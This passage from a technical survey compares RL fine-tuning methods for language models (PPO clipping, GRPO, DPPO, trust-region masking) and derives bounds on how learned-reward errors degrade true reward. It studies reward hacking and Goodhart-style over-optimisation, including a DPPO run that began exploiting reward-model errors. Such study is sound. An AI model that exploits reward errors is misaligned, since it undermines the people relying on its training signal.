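The number of passes over each batch also affects whether PPO stays within the ratio limit. In *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025), PPO with ten epochs per batch consistently broke the limit but still performed better than PPO with one epoch, which stayed within it. Staying within the limit is therefore a poor measure of success, at least when the reward is the simulator's own score and moving too far only slows learning.

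### How much of PPO's performance comes from clipping

Standard PPO code contains many features that have nothing to do with clipping. Engstrom and colleagues list nine that the PPO paper barely describes or leaves out, including rescaling the rewards, normalising the inputs, lowering the learning rate over time and capping the size of the gradient. To separate their effect from that of the algorithm, the researchers trained at least 80 agents for each of these combinations:

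| Method | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the extra features | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the extra features | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO with extra features but no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

Without the extra features, PPO scores about 100 points higher than TRPO on Hopper and Humanoid and 56 points lower on Walker2d. Adding the features raises PPO's score by 557 points on Walker2d, 371 on Hopper and 132 on Humanoid. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that the features account for most of PPO's advantage over TRPO. They also say that the core algorithm makes no significant difference once the features are the same. That is too strong for Humanoid, where TRPO with the features leads PPO by 224 points and the confidence intervals are far apart.

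*Mirror Descent Policy Optimization* (2020) finds that TRPO consistently beats PPO, with and without such features. Wang and colleagues, however, found that PPO earned an average reward of 6,621 on Humanoid, against 4,254 for TRPO. The ranking evidently depends on implementation and tuning, and none of these comparisons shows that one method is better in general.

Wang and colleagues argue that clipping is necessary, although the last row of the table seems to suggest otherwise. When they removed clipping or widened the range to ε = 0.6, training failed on every task. With the wider range, the largest KL divergence reached 40.

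The tuning probably explains much of the conflict. Engstrom and colleagues tuned PPO without clipping and chose learning rates 5 to 7.5 times lower than for standard PPO. They also capped the size of the gradient, which they did not do for standard PPO in these runs. Small steps can replace clipping if someone has tuned them for the task. An operator who removes clipping but keeps the old learning rate would probably get a score closer to the −0.39 in the PPO paper.

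### GRPO: clipping with a group average

To estimate each action's advantage, PPO needs an estimate of the average return in that situation. It usually gets this from a second network, the value model, which trains alongside the policy. When the policy is a language model, the value model is often about as large.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, keeps PPO's clipping and replaces the value model with an average over several responses to the same prompt. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the advantage of response i in a group as

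Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four responses have learned rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, the mean is 0.4, the standard deviation is 0.14 and the advantages are −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage and clips each token's ratio as PPO does. Lambert notes that GRPO often needs many more responses per prompt than PPO, because each score is meaningful only relative to the others in its group.

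Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the differences between rewards. Rewards of 0.38, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.42 produce the same advantages as the group above, although the differences are ten times smaller and may be within the reward model's error. As with TRPO, the size of the step is then a poor measure of how much better the preferred response is.

### Two limits in one objective

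The GRPO objective in *DeepSeekMath* contains a second limit. In simplified form, it averages this quantity over all the tokens in a group of responses:

min[wA, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

The ratio w compares the new policy with the behaviour policy, and the KL penalty compares it with the reference policy, π_ref.

Suppose a token has a probability of 0.20 under the reference policy, earlier updates have raised it to 0.40, and the current update raises it to 0.44. The ratio to the behaviour policy is 1.1, inside the clip range, so a positive advantage can still push the probability up. The ratio to the reference policy is 2.2, and the penalty pushes the probability down. If there is only one other possible token, the KL divergence from the new policy is 0.003 to the behaviour policy and 0.147 to the reference policy.

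Computing the KL divergence exactly would require a sum over the whole vocabulary at every token. GRPO uses an estimate from the chosen token alone. With u as the token's probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the new one, the estimate is

u − ln u − 1

This estimate is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. With the old policy as the reference, it is 0.046 for a short completion and 0.193 for a long one. Weighting these by the new policy's probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 gives 0.105, the exact KL divergence from the first example. The average is exact only if the tokens come from the new policy. In practice they come from the behaviour policy, so the estimate becomes less accurate as an update proceeds.

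PPO for language models usually has both limits too, but it applies the reference penalty in a different place. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that PPO subtracts the penalty from the reward at each token, so the penalty becomes part of the advantage. GRPO puts the penalty directly in the objective, which keeps calculating advantages simple.

A "KL penalty" can therefore be measured from different policies, and it helps to check which one a description of training means. The DeepSeek-R1 developers periodically replaced the reference policy with the latest one to give the model more room to explore, so the penalty measured only the change since the last replacement. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trains small models from scratch, with no earlier model to serve as a reference. It measures GRPO's penalty from the behaviour policy, so the penalty acts as a second limit on each update, alongside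 clipping. Without the penalty, GRPO's errors increased during training on tasks that gave a reward only at the end, even though clipping was still in place.

Some methods drop the reference penalty. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025), a variant of GRPO, omits it for simplicity and to save the memory a reference model would use. The only remaining limit is clipping, which restricts how far the policy can move from its latest version and resets that starting point with every new batch.

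## Where does PPO's clipping fail in language models, and what replaces it?

Clipping limits the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities, while trust-region theory limits how much probability moves in total. A language model picks each token from a large vocabulary in which most tokens are very unlikely, so a token's ratio can change greatly while very little probability moves. Several newer methods therefore measure the probability that moves, either at each token or across a whole response. They also have to account for the different probabilities that the serving software and the training software assign to the same text.

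### A large ratio can be a small change

Qi and colleagues illustrate the problem with two tokens:

| | Rare token | Common token |
|---|---|---|
| Old probability | 0.0001 | 0.99 |
| New probability | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| Ratio | 100 | 0.81 |
| Within the limits of 0.8 and 1.2? | No | Yes |
| Probability moved | 0.0099 | 0.19 |

PPO stops raising the rare token's probability if that token's advantage is positive, but it can keep lowering the common token's probability if that token's advantage is negative, even though the common token has already lost 19 times as much probability as the rare one gained.

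The clip range is proportional to the old probability. With limits of 0.8 and 1.2, a token's probability can change by a fifth before its gradient disappears, which is 0.00002 for a token that had probability 0.0001 and 0.198 for one that had 0.99. The total variation distance between the new policy and the behaviour policy is half the average of |w − 1| over all the tokens the behaviour policy could produce, where w is the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. Clipping checks |w − 1| only for the sampled token, which gives a very noisy estimate of that distance.

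To test whether this slows learning, Qi and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on maths problems without clipping tokens whose old probability was below 0.1. The model learned substantially faster. In another run, they listed the tokens that clipping blocked most often. These included many numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait" and "Since", which they consider important for reasoning. But the lists also include "the" and the comma. They are weaker evidence than the training result because they rank tokens by count, so a common token can rank high even if clipping rarely affects it.

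### Clip-Higher, CISPO and GSPO

Other developers had already changed clipping for related reasons. Clip-Higher raises only the upper limit, for example from 1.2 to 1.28. According to Qi and colleagues, its developers had noticed that tokens useful for exploration often start with a low probability and soon reach the upper limit. Raising the limit helps a very rare token only a little. If every update stops at the limit, a token's probability takes 26 updates to rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 with a limit of 1.2, and 19 with a limit of 1.28.

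Qi and colleagues also tested the two limits separately on tokens whose probability under the old policy was below 0.1. Removing only the upper limit kept the model's output varied but did not significantly speed up learning. Removing only the lower limit made early learning much faster, but output variety and reward later fell. Removing both worked best, so the upper limit does not seem to be the main obstacle, contrary to the assumption behind Clip-Higher.

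CISPO, which MiniMax used to train its M1 model, is based on the same observation about rare but important tokens. It keeps the gradient of every token and caps the ratio that multiplies it. With a cap of 3, a token with a ratio of 100 still contributes to the update, with a weight of 3. CISPO limits the influence of each token but not the distance between the old and new policies.

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) clips a single ratio for each response, the geometric mean of its token ratios. Its developers argue that the ratio should cover the whole response because the reward does. But the average can hide a large change at one token. If the probability of the common token above falls from 0.99 to 0.80 and the probabilities of the other 999 tokens in a response stay the same, the mean ratio is 0.9998. Limits can also be too tight. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026)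 describes earlier runs in which limits of 0.999 and 1.001 on a geometric-mean ratio rejected up to 99% of the data, and training collapsed.

### DPPO: limiting the probability that moves

Qi and colleagues propose Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), which keeps the structure of PPO and changes the test for blocking a token. Each token's term in the objective is M × w × A, where A is the advantage and the mask M is

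M = 0 if D > δ and A(w − 1) > 0, and 1 otherwise

D is the distance between the behaviour policy and the new policy at that token, measured as total variation or KL divergence, and δ is the trust-region radius. The second condition means the token's own gradient would push its probability further from the old value. Like PPO, DPPO never blocks a gradient that would bring the probability back. Replacing D with |w − 1| gives PPO's clipping rule.

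Calculating D exactly would mean keeping a probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position, which takes too much memory. The binary approximation merges all the tokens except the logged one, a:

D_TV = |μ(a) − π(a)|

D_KL = μ(a) ln [μ(a) / π(a)] + (1 − μ(a)) ln [(1 − μ(a)) / (1 − π(a))]

The rare token above has a D_TV of 0.0099 and a D_KL of 0.0095, and the common token has a D_TV of 0.19 and a D_KL of 0.18. In their small-scale tests, Qi and colleagues set the limit δ to 0.15 for total variation and 0.05 for KL divergence. Either limit lets the rare token continue and blocks the common one. In most of their larger runs they raised the total variation limit to 0.2, which would let both continue.

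The top-K approximation keeps the 20 most probable tokens and the logged one, and merges the rest. Merging tokens can hide changes in probability but never exaggerate them, so both approximations either match the true distance or underestimate it. In the earlier example of three suggestions, an update left the logged one at 0.5 and moved 0.199 of probability between the other two. The binary distance is zero, while the top-K distance would include the whole change. In practice the two approximations performed about equally well. In one run the 20 most probable tokens held 99.4% of the probability at the start and 99.9% after 100 steps, so top-K missed very little.

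DPPO still uses the logged token's ratio to determine an update's direction. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) instead derives the direction from the divergence itself. Suppose the probabilities of three possible tokens have gone from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.51, 0.09 and 0.40, and the log contains the first token, with a positive advantage. The KL divergence is 0.21 and the ratio is 1.02, so the top-K version of DPPO with KL blocks the update. But a gradient step in favour of the first token would also lower the other tokens' logits, the third token's most of all. The third token's probability had risen too much, so the KL divergence would fall.

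### Why the data can be off-policy before the first update

Developers usually generate responses with one program built for speed, such as vLLM, and train the model with another, such as Megatron. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the two programs load the same parameters but use different low-level routines, add numbers in different orders and round to different precisions. They therefore assign different probabilities to the same token, so even responses generated with the current parameters are off-policy.

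The two programs usually assign a token nearly the same probability, but occasionally they differ greatly. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports a small average difference but a maximum of 1.0, which means that one program gave a token a probability near 1 and the other gave it a probability near 0. Li and colleagues explain how this can happen in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. A rounding difference can change which subnetworks the model uses, so a token with a probability of 0.9 in one program may have a probability of 0.001 in the other.

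If the serving program gives the lower number, the ratio is 900 before any learning. Clipping does not help if that token has a negative advantage, because PPO's minimum then keeps the unclipped term, and the rounding error produces a huge gradient.

The full ratio between the new policy and the behaviour policy has two parts:

w = (training program, old parameters / serving program, old parameters) × (training program, new parameters / training program, old parameters)

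The full ratio is the mismatch ratio between the training and serving programs multiplied by the update ratio. Many open-source implementations recompute the old probabilities in the training program and clip only the update ratio. Suppose the serving program gave a token a probability of 0.90, the training program gives it 0.54 with the same parameters, and the update lowers it to 0.459. The update ratio is 0.459/0.54 = 0.85, which is within the usual limits, but the full ratio is 0.459/0.90 = 0.51.

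Mismatch matters for a live system because users react to the serving program's output. To measure how far an update moves the model from the behaviour policy, an operator has to save each token's probability when the model generates it, because, as Hu and colleagues point out, recomputing it later may give a different number. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two other ways a log can be wrong. The serving program may exclude unlikely tokens before sampling (top-p sampling), so it should report probabilities from the distribution it sampled from. And if the log stores only text, the training program may split it into different tokens, so the log should store the tokens themselves.

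### What made training collapse

Qi and colleagues tested the effect of mismatch by training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1,460 maths problems that it could already solve some of the time. With a stable method, the model should eventually solve all of them. Each round used eight responses to each of 64 problems and took four gradient steps. The reward depended only on whether the answer was right, so errors in a learned reward could not explain a collapse.

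| Method | Limit on each token | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting by the full ratio | None | Mismatch grew, then performance collapsed |
| CISPO | None, but weights capped at 3 | Collapsed early |
| MiniRL, a variant of PPO | Clipping, measured from recomputed probabilities | Collapsed |
| DPPO | Divergence, measured from the behaviour policy | Stable, with nearly all problems solved |
| DPPO, changed in one respect | KL divergence, measured from recomputed probabilities | Collapsed |

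The last two rows give the clearest comparison because they differ only in the policy from which the algorithm measures distance. Measuring from the behaviour policy also avoids the recomputation, which Qi and colleagues estimate at about 25% of training compute.

They then looked for the smallest restriction that would prevent collapse. Starting from the method with no limit, they blocked updates only to tokens that were in negatively scored responses and whose probability had fallen by at least 0.5 from its value under the behaviour policy. This stabilised training, although it blocked at most 0.5% of updates. A threshold of 0.8 was too loose, and 0.5 failed when they measured the fall from recomputed probabilities. They suggest that strongly penalising a token to which the model assigns a high probability may damage what the model has already learned.

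This is good evidence that a few large reductions caused the collapse, but it does not favour DPPO over clipping. A token whose probability falls by 0.5 or more has a ratio of at most 0.5, so ordinary clipping would also block its update if the algorithm measured the ratio relative to the behaviour policy.

The larger runs are better evidence for DPPO's own rule. Qi and colleagues trained models with up to 30 billion parameters on about 13,000 maths problems in five configurations, and measured every limit from the behaviour policy. DPPO learned faster than GRPO with Clip-Higher and ended with higher scores on two maths competitions in all five. Its results were similar for total variation limits from 0.10 to 0.20, whereas GRPO's varied more with its upper limit. All of these results come from DPPO's developers. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* accepts their criticism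 of clipping and builds on the binary approximation.

Qi and colleagues conclude that a trust region is essential even at very small learning rates. Hu and colleagues trained the same model on the same 1,460 problems and found that it mattered less. Without a trust region, the model's average score on the two competitions rose from about 22% to 31% and then levelled off, but did not collapse in nearly 6,000 updates. With a trust region on whole responses, it reached 34%. Hu and colleagues averaged the loss differently and took one gradient step per batch instead of Qi and colleagues' four, so the need for a trust region probably depends on how much the rest of the algorithm changes the policy.

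Researchers also disagree about capping the ratio. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* lists capping as a correction for numerical differences between the two programs. But in Qi and colleagues' tests, adding a cap made both unstable methods collapse sooner, possibly because capping mostly reduces the weight of rare tokens.

### DPPO on a learned reward

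Qi and colleagues also compared DPPO with GRPO on open-ended requests, using a reward model in place of correct answers. DPPO raised the learned reward faster and further with both models they tried. They evaluated one of them on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with those of another system:

| | Learned reward at step 150 | AlpacaEval win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
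| Before training | – | 69.4% | 59.4% |
| GRPO | 36.7 | 72.2% | 77.1% |
| DPPO | 51.3 | 79.9% | 80.9% |

Up to step 150, the higher learned reward came with better answers as measured by AlpacaEval, an outside benchmark. Qi and colleagues attribute the later fall in DPPO's AlpacaEval score to reward hacking, in which the policy exploits errors in the reward model. Because they used AlpacaEval to choose step 150, the DPPO result looks somewhat better than an operator could expect without such a check.

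DPPO's mask uses only probabilities and the sign of the advantage, so a faster rise in the learned reward is not evidence of a higher true reward. If the reward model overrates a response, a more efficient optimiser will increase that response's probability more quickly. Comparing methods at the same step can also mislead. At step 450 GRPO had a learned reward of 45.2, still below DPPO's at step 150, so GRPO may not have reached the point where its answers start getting worse. Plotting each method's outside score against its learned reward would compare them more fairly.

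DPPO's greater freedom with rare tokens could be a disadvantage here. Responses that the old policy seldom gave may also be rare in the reward model's training data, which would make their scores less reliable. With clipping, a token's probability needs at least 26 updates to rise from 0.0001 to 0.01, if each update stops at the limit. DPPO would allow the same change in one update, so an operator would have much less time to notice that users dislike the result.

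### Rejecting whole responses

DPPO and clipping both decide token by token whether to block a gradient. Li and colleagues argue that this is not enough, because blocking one token's gradient doesn't change the text that follows it. The later tokens still come from a context that the new policy might rarely produce, and their gradients still count toward the update.

Li and colleagues' method, Trust Region Masking, discards the whole response if the KL divergence at any token exceeds a threshold. It computes the divergence from both programs' full distributions, so it catches changes that the binary approximation misses. Li and colleagues say this needs no extra inference, but it does require storing the distributions, and Qi and colleagues note that vLLM returns probabilities for at most 20 candidates per token.

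Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems with a threshold of either 0.05 on the largest KL divergence or 0.001 on the average. With either threshold, training stayed stable and the model kept improving. Clipping made the mismatch grow faster than weighting tokens by their ratios did, and lowered the score. When they doubled the thresholds, training worked only with both applied together.

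Masking does not by itself provide the guarantee in Li and colleagues' theory, which requires the divergence to stay below the threshold in every context the model could reach. The method rejects responses only when this condition fails, and then the guarantee doesn't apply, however few it rejects. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and describe two more modest uses for masking: discarding responses that would cause destructive updates, and giving a warning when the acceptance rate falls. They recommend keeping that rate above 70%.

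A limit on the largest token divergence in a response also rejects long responses more often, because they have more tokens that could exceed it. If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the limit, independently of the others, the method accepts about 90% of responses with 1,000 tokens but only 37% of those with 10,000. Limiting the average divergence over the response instead largely removes this bias.

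FlashREINFORCE uses such an average. It calculates DPPO's binary KL divergence at every token and rejects the response if the mean exceeds a threshold, usually between 0.001 and 0.01 in these experiments. Hu and colleagues compared this with applying the same measure and a threshold of 0.001 to single tokens:

| What the filter removes | Updates | Score on a maths competition (peak → last) | Last training reward |
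|---|---|---|---|
| Whole responses | 2,160 | 55.6% → 53.1% | 0.23 |
| Single tokens | 1,237 | 51.9% → 26.3% | 0.01 |

The result supports Li and colleagues' argument but does not test DPPO. The single-token filter used a threshold 50 times tighter than DPPO's and removed tokens regardless of gradient direction, including those that would have moved the policy back.

Averaging can also hide a large change in a single token. If one token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.40 in a 1,000-token response and nothing else changes, the mean KL divergence is about 0.0009, and the response passes even the strictest of these thresholds. Qi and colleagues blamed this kind of change for collapse. To prevent both gradual drift and sudden jumps, an operator would need to limit both the average and the maximum, as Li and colleagues do in their combined version.

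Dropping all negatively scored responses to avoid harmful reductions can make a model perform worse. When Hu and colleagues did this with a model that could run Python code, it stopped using the tool, and its average score was 9.8%, compared with 36.2% when they kept those responses. They keep them but average the loss within each response first, so that a long failure counts no more than a short one. When they gave every token equal weight instead, the share of responses that reached the length limit rose from 19% to 45% in about 150 updates.

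FlashREINFORCE also suits live use because it needs only one response per prompt. GRPO compares several responses to the same prompt, but a user normally sees and reacts to only one. FlashREINFORCE instead subtracts the average reward of the whole batch, which scored within half a point of subtracting a group average when the rest of the method was kept the same. These experiments rewarded correct answers or completed tasks, which a program can check. User reactions are much noisier, and a whole-response limit does not correct a reward model that interprets them incorrectly.

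## How much harm can an error in the learned reward do within a given distance?

A trust region limits how far a policy moves but doesn't correct errors in the learned reward. The limit still matters because it restricts how much probability can move to actions that the reward model overrates. The calculations below use the one-action case, where the surrogate adds no error of its own on average.

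### Separating the error from the gain

Write the learned reward r̂ as the true reward r plus an error e. Averaging over the actions of the new policy π and of the reference policy, then subtracting, gives

E_π[r] − E_ref[r] = (E_π[r̂] − E_ref[r̂]) − (E_π[e] − E_ref[e])

The true gain is the predicted gain minus the change in average error. An error that is the same for every action cancels, so the damage comes from moving probability towards actions with larger errors. In the earlier example, the error is 0 for the short completion and 0.30 for the long one. The update raises the probability of the long completion from 0.2 to 0.4, which raises the average error from 0.06 to 0.12. The predicted gain was 0.04, so the true gain is 0.04 − 0.06 = −0.02.

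Nobody knows the error of each action, but three inequalities limit how much its average can change:

| Upper limit on the change in average error | What it assumes | Value for the two completions |
|---|---|---|
| TV × (largest error − smallest error) | Errors have a finite range | 0.060 |
| √(χ² × variance of the error) | The variance under the reference policy is finite | 0.060 |
| σ√(2 KL) | Errors are sub-Gaussian with scale σ | 0.069 |

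The first limit holds because moving one unit of probability between actions can change the expected error by at most the error's full range. To use this limit, an operator has to know the worst error on any action, including actions nobody has tried.

The second bound uses the chi-squared divergence, χ² = Σ (π − π_ref)² / π_ref, which weights a change more heavily when the action is rare under the reference policy. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) shows that the bound follows from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. The reference policy must also give some probability to every action that π might take. An operator can estimate the variance by checking the true reward on a sample of the reference policy's actions.

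In the third, "sub-Gaussian" means that large errors are at least as rare as under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Formally, the average of exp(λ(e − ē)) under the reference policy is at most exp(λ²σ²/2) for every λ, where ē is the average error. An error with a finite range is always sub-Gaussian, with σ at most half the range. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) states the inequality for the reward, and it holds equally for the error.

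### The best policy under a KL penalty

RLHF usually subtracts β × KL(π‖π_ref) from the average learned reward. If the policy can take any form, the maximum is at

π*(a) = π_ref(a) exp(r̂(a)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this formula into the objective shows why:

E_π[r̂] − β KL(π‖π_ref) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*)

Only the last term depends on π, and the KL divergence in that term reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*. Mroueh notes that the best policy within a fixed KL radius has the same form, with β set by the radius. A penalty and a radius therefore give the same family of policies.

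The sub-Gaussian limit also follows from the identity. Replacing r̂ with e − ē shows that the average error can rise by at most β KL + σ²/(2β) for any positive β. Choosing β = σ/√(2 KL) makes this bound equal to σ√(2 KL).

### Three answers, one of them overrated

Suppose the reference policy gives three answers with probabilities 0.600, 0.399 and 0.001. Their true rewards are 0.4, 0.7 and 0. The learned reward is right about the first two but gives the third 2.0. The formula then produces these policies:

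| Coefficient β | Probabilities of the three answers | Average learned reward | Average true reward | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.600, 0.399, 0.001 | 0.521 | 0.519 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.525, 0.471, 0.004 | 0.548 | 0.540 | 0.014 |
| 0.5 | 0.444, 0.538, 0.018 | 0.590 | 0.554 | 0.080 |
| 0.2 | 0.112, 0.333, 0.555 | 1.388 | 0.278 | 3.3 |

At first, the policy mostly shifts probability from the first answer to the better second one. The true reward peaks at 0.555, when β is about 0.44 and the KL divergence is about 0.12. It falls below its starting value when β drops to about 0.29, at a KL divergence of 0.6.

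The decline is steep because training multiplies the odds of the third answer against the second by exp(1.3/β), which is 3.7 at β = 1, 13 at β = 0.5 and 665 at β = 0.2.

Differentiating the formula shows that as 1/β increases, the average true reward changes at a rate exactly equal to the covariance of true and learned reward under the current policy. Under the reference policy, the two rewards have a correlation of 0.91, which would suggest that the reward model is good. The correlation under the current policy is zero when the average true reward peaks and negative afterwards. An operator who checks the reward model only on the reference policy's answers would still measure 0.91.

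The three limits differ a great deal in how well they track the error:

| Coefficient β | Actual rise in average error | Total variation limit | Chi-squared limit | Sub-Gaussian limit (σ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.007 | 0.15 | 0.012 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.034 | 0.31 | 0.039 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 1.108 | 1.108 | 1.109 | 2.55 |

The chi-squared limit is close throughout because the error is on a rare answer, and chi-squared divergence is most sensitive to rare answers. As β falls from 1 to 0.2, KL rises about 230-fold and chi-squared rises about 9,000-fold, from 0.034 to 308.

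Laidlaw and colleagues turn the chi-squared limit into a lower bound on the true gain. They rescale both rewards to have a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, and use their correlation there, ρ:

true gain / σ_r ≥ (1/ρ) × [predicted gain / σ_r̂ − √((1 − ρ²) χ²)]

Here σ_r and σ_r̂ are the standard deviations of the two rewards before rescaling. In the three-answer example, the bound guarantees a true gain of at least 0.016 at β = 1, where the actual gain is 0.020, and at least 0.032 at β = 0.5, where the actual gain is 0.035. At β = 0.2, the bound allows a loss of up to 0.247, and the actual loss is 0.241.

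These numbers are so accurate partly because the calculation uses the exact correlation. An operator would have to estimate it from a sample, and a sample of 1,000 of the reference policy's answers would have a 37% chance of not including the third answer. The estimated correlation would then be 1, the estimated error variance would be 0, and the bound would equal the whole predicted gain at any distance. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that the bound is sometimes at or below zero for every policy, even when some policy improves both rewards.

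### Penalising moves onto rare actions

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL is too weak a penalty for an imperfect reward model. If learned rewards lie between 0 and R, the best policy under a KL penalty with coefficient β can multiply an action's probability by up to roughly exp(R/β). Adding a chi-squared penalty (half the quantity defined above) with the same coefficient reduces this limit to roughly 1 + R/β. For R = 2 and β = 0.2, these limits are about 22,000 and 11.

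In the three-answer example with β = 0.2, the combined penalty holds the third answer at 0.6% instead of 56%. The average true reward is 0.571, higher than any KL penalty alone can reach. But the penalty depends only on probabilities, so it would also have held the third answer at 0.6% if that answer had really been worth 2.0. And if β is small enough, the policy still gives the third answer almost every time.

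Huang and colleagues justify chi-squared in terms of the coverage coefficient, the average of π/π_ref over the new policy's actions, which equals 1 + χ² as defined above. It measures how well a reward model trained on the reference policy's actions is likely to perform on the new policy's. The preference data their method needs to match a given policy grows in proportion to that policy's coverage coefficient, which is 309 for the last row of the table.

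When actions affect later situations, the distance has to cover situations as well as actions. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a simulated insulin controller that learns to give slightly less insulin at each step because its reward counts the cost of insulin. Its action probabilities stay close to those of the original policy, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. They prove that in such tasks, almost any penalty based only on action probabilities fails to guarantee a gain in true reward. Their bound compares how often each policy visits each combination of situation and action. For a chatbot that answers once, the two kinds of distance are equivalent.

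### Why Gaussian errors never cause over-optimisation

Suppose that, in a given situation, the true and learned rewards of the reference policy's actions follow a joint normal distribution with a positive correlation ρ. Weighting actions by exp(r̂/β) shifts the averages of both rewards but leaves their variances and covariance unchanged. The gains are

learned reward: σ_r̂ √(2 KL)
true reward: ρ σ_r √(2 KL)

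The true reward therefore keeps rising as the radius grows. If both standard deviations are 1 and ρ is 0.5, a KL divergence of 2 raises the learned reward by 2 and the true reward by 1. At a KL divergence of 8, the gains are 4 and 2. The average error also grows without limit, but even with a reward model this poor, the true reward rises by half the predicted gain.

Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) shows that when true reward and error are jointly normal, the correlation between learned and true reward falls towards zero among the highest-scoring actions, even though their average true reward keeps rising. The learned reward is then little help in finding the best of these actions.

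Over-optimisation therefore occurs only if extreme errors are more common than under a normal distribution, or if errors depend on the action in a way that makes high scores misleading.

### Heavy-tailed errors

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which optimising the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form occurs depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. A tail is heavy if it shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

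*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL limit does not bound the average error when errors in the learned reward are heavy-tailed. If a policy raises the probability of errors above a threshold t to c/t, the average error rises by about c or more, however high t is, because each of those errors is larger than t. The KL divergence from the original policy is about (c/t) ln[(c/t)/p], where p is the original probability of an error above t. With a heavy tail, −ln p grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises.

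With c = 10, a heavy tail in which errors exceed t with probability 1/t³ can be compared with a light one in which the probability is e⁻ᵗ:

| Threshold t | New probability of a larger error | Heavy tail: rise in average error | Heavy tail: KL | Light tail: rise in average error | Light tail: KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 15 | 0.15 | 10 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 15 | 0.0003 | 10 | 10 |

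A large enough c can raise the learned reward by any amount at any KL divergence above zero, and Kwa and colleagues prove that the same is true of language-model policies. But if the true reward has light tails, its average must stay close to its starting value when the KL divergence is near zero. The outcome they call catastrophic Goodhart is therefore milder than the name suggests, because the learned reward becomes enormous while the true reward barely changes.

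Other distances rule this out under suitable conditions. In the heavy-tailed example, the error has a finite variance, so a limit on chi-squared divergence caps the rise in average error. The two policies in that example have chi-squared divergences of about 100,000 and 100 million. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves a similar result for Rényi divergence, a family of distances that includes KL as a limiting case. The result covers tails that shrink at least as fast as exp(−xᵃ) for some positive a, which includes many heavy tails but not 1/t³.

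The result for KL is more worrying if training is likely to find such policies. In the table's first row, the reference policy produces an error above 1,000 only once in a billion actions, so one would probably never appear in training on sampled responses. Kwa and colleagues say that these policies are only one family of high scorers and that the outcome depends on the training dynamics. They think that learned reward and KL would more likely both keep growing if the penalty coefficient were fixed. They are more worried about training that holds KL at a target, because a policy could then raise its score by making its rare exploits more extreme while its ordinary answers got worse.

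They also tested two open reward models. On 16,000 responses from a chat model, the scores of the larger one, Starling 7B, looked roughly normal. Its scores on random tokens were harder to classify. An automated search for high-scoring text found a sequence with a score of 2.24, against an average of 0.33. Its log-probability was about −1,340, so a policy that used it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the original policy and raise the average score by only 0.02. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, and light-tailed scores only suggest light-tailed errors. Still, these reward models don't seem to allow the large score gains at small KL divergence that the theorem describes.

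A bounded learned reward, such as a predicted chance of acceptance, removes the problem. Bounding the reward is safe only if the true reward has no important extremes. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading program. If developers clipped its rewards, they would no longer distinguish very large gains and losses from moderate ones.

In the online discussion *catastrophic goodhart in rl with kl penalty*, one commenter expects true rewards to have tails about as heavy as the errors, in which case a very high score might reflect real value. They conclude that almost nothing can be predicted unless error and true reward are independent. Another commenter accepts that the two won't be independent but doubts that outcomes with enormous overestimates would turn out well.

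### Errors that grow on rare actions

Independence matters for light-tailed errors as well. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of an unbounded true reward, weakening the KL penalty raises the average true reward without limit. In their counterexample without independence, the true reward is normal with standard deviation 1. The learned reward has a normal error with standard deviation 2 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and no error otherwise.

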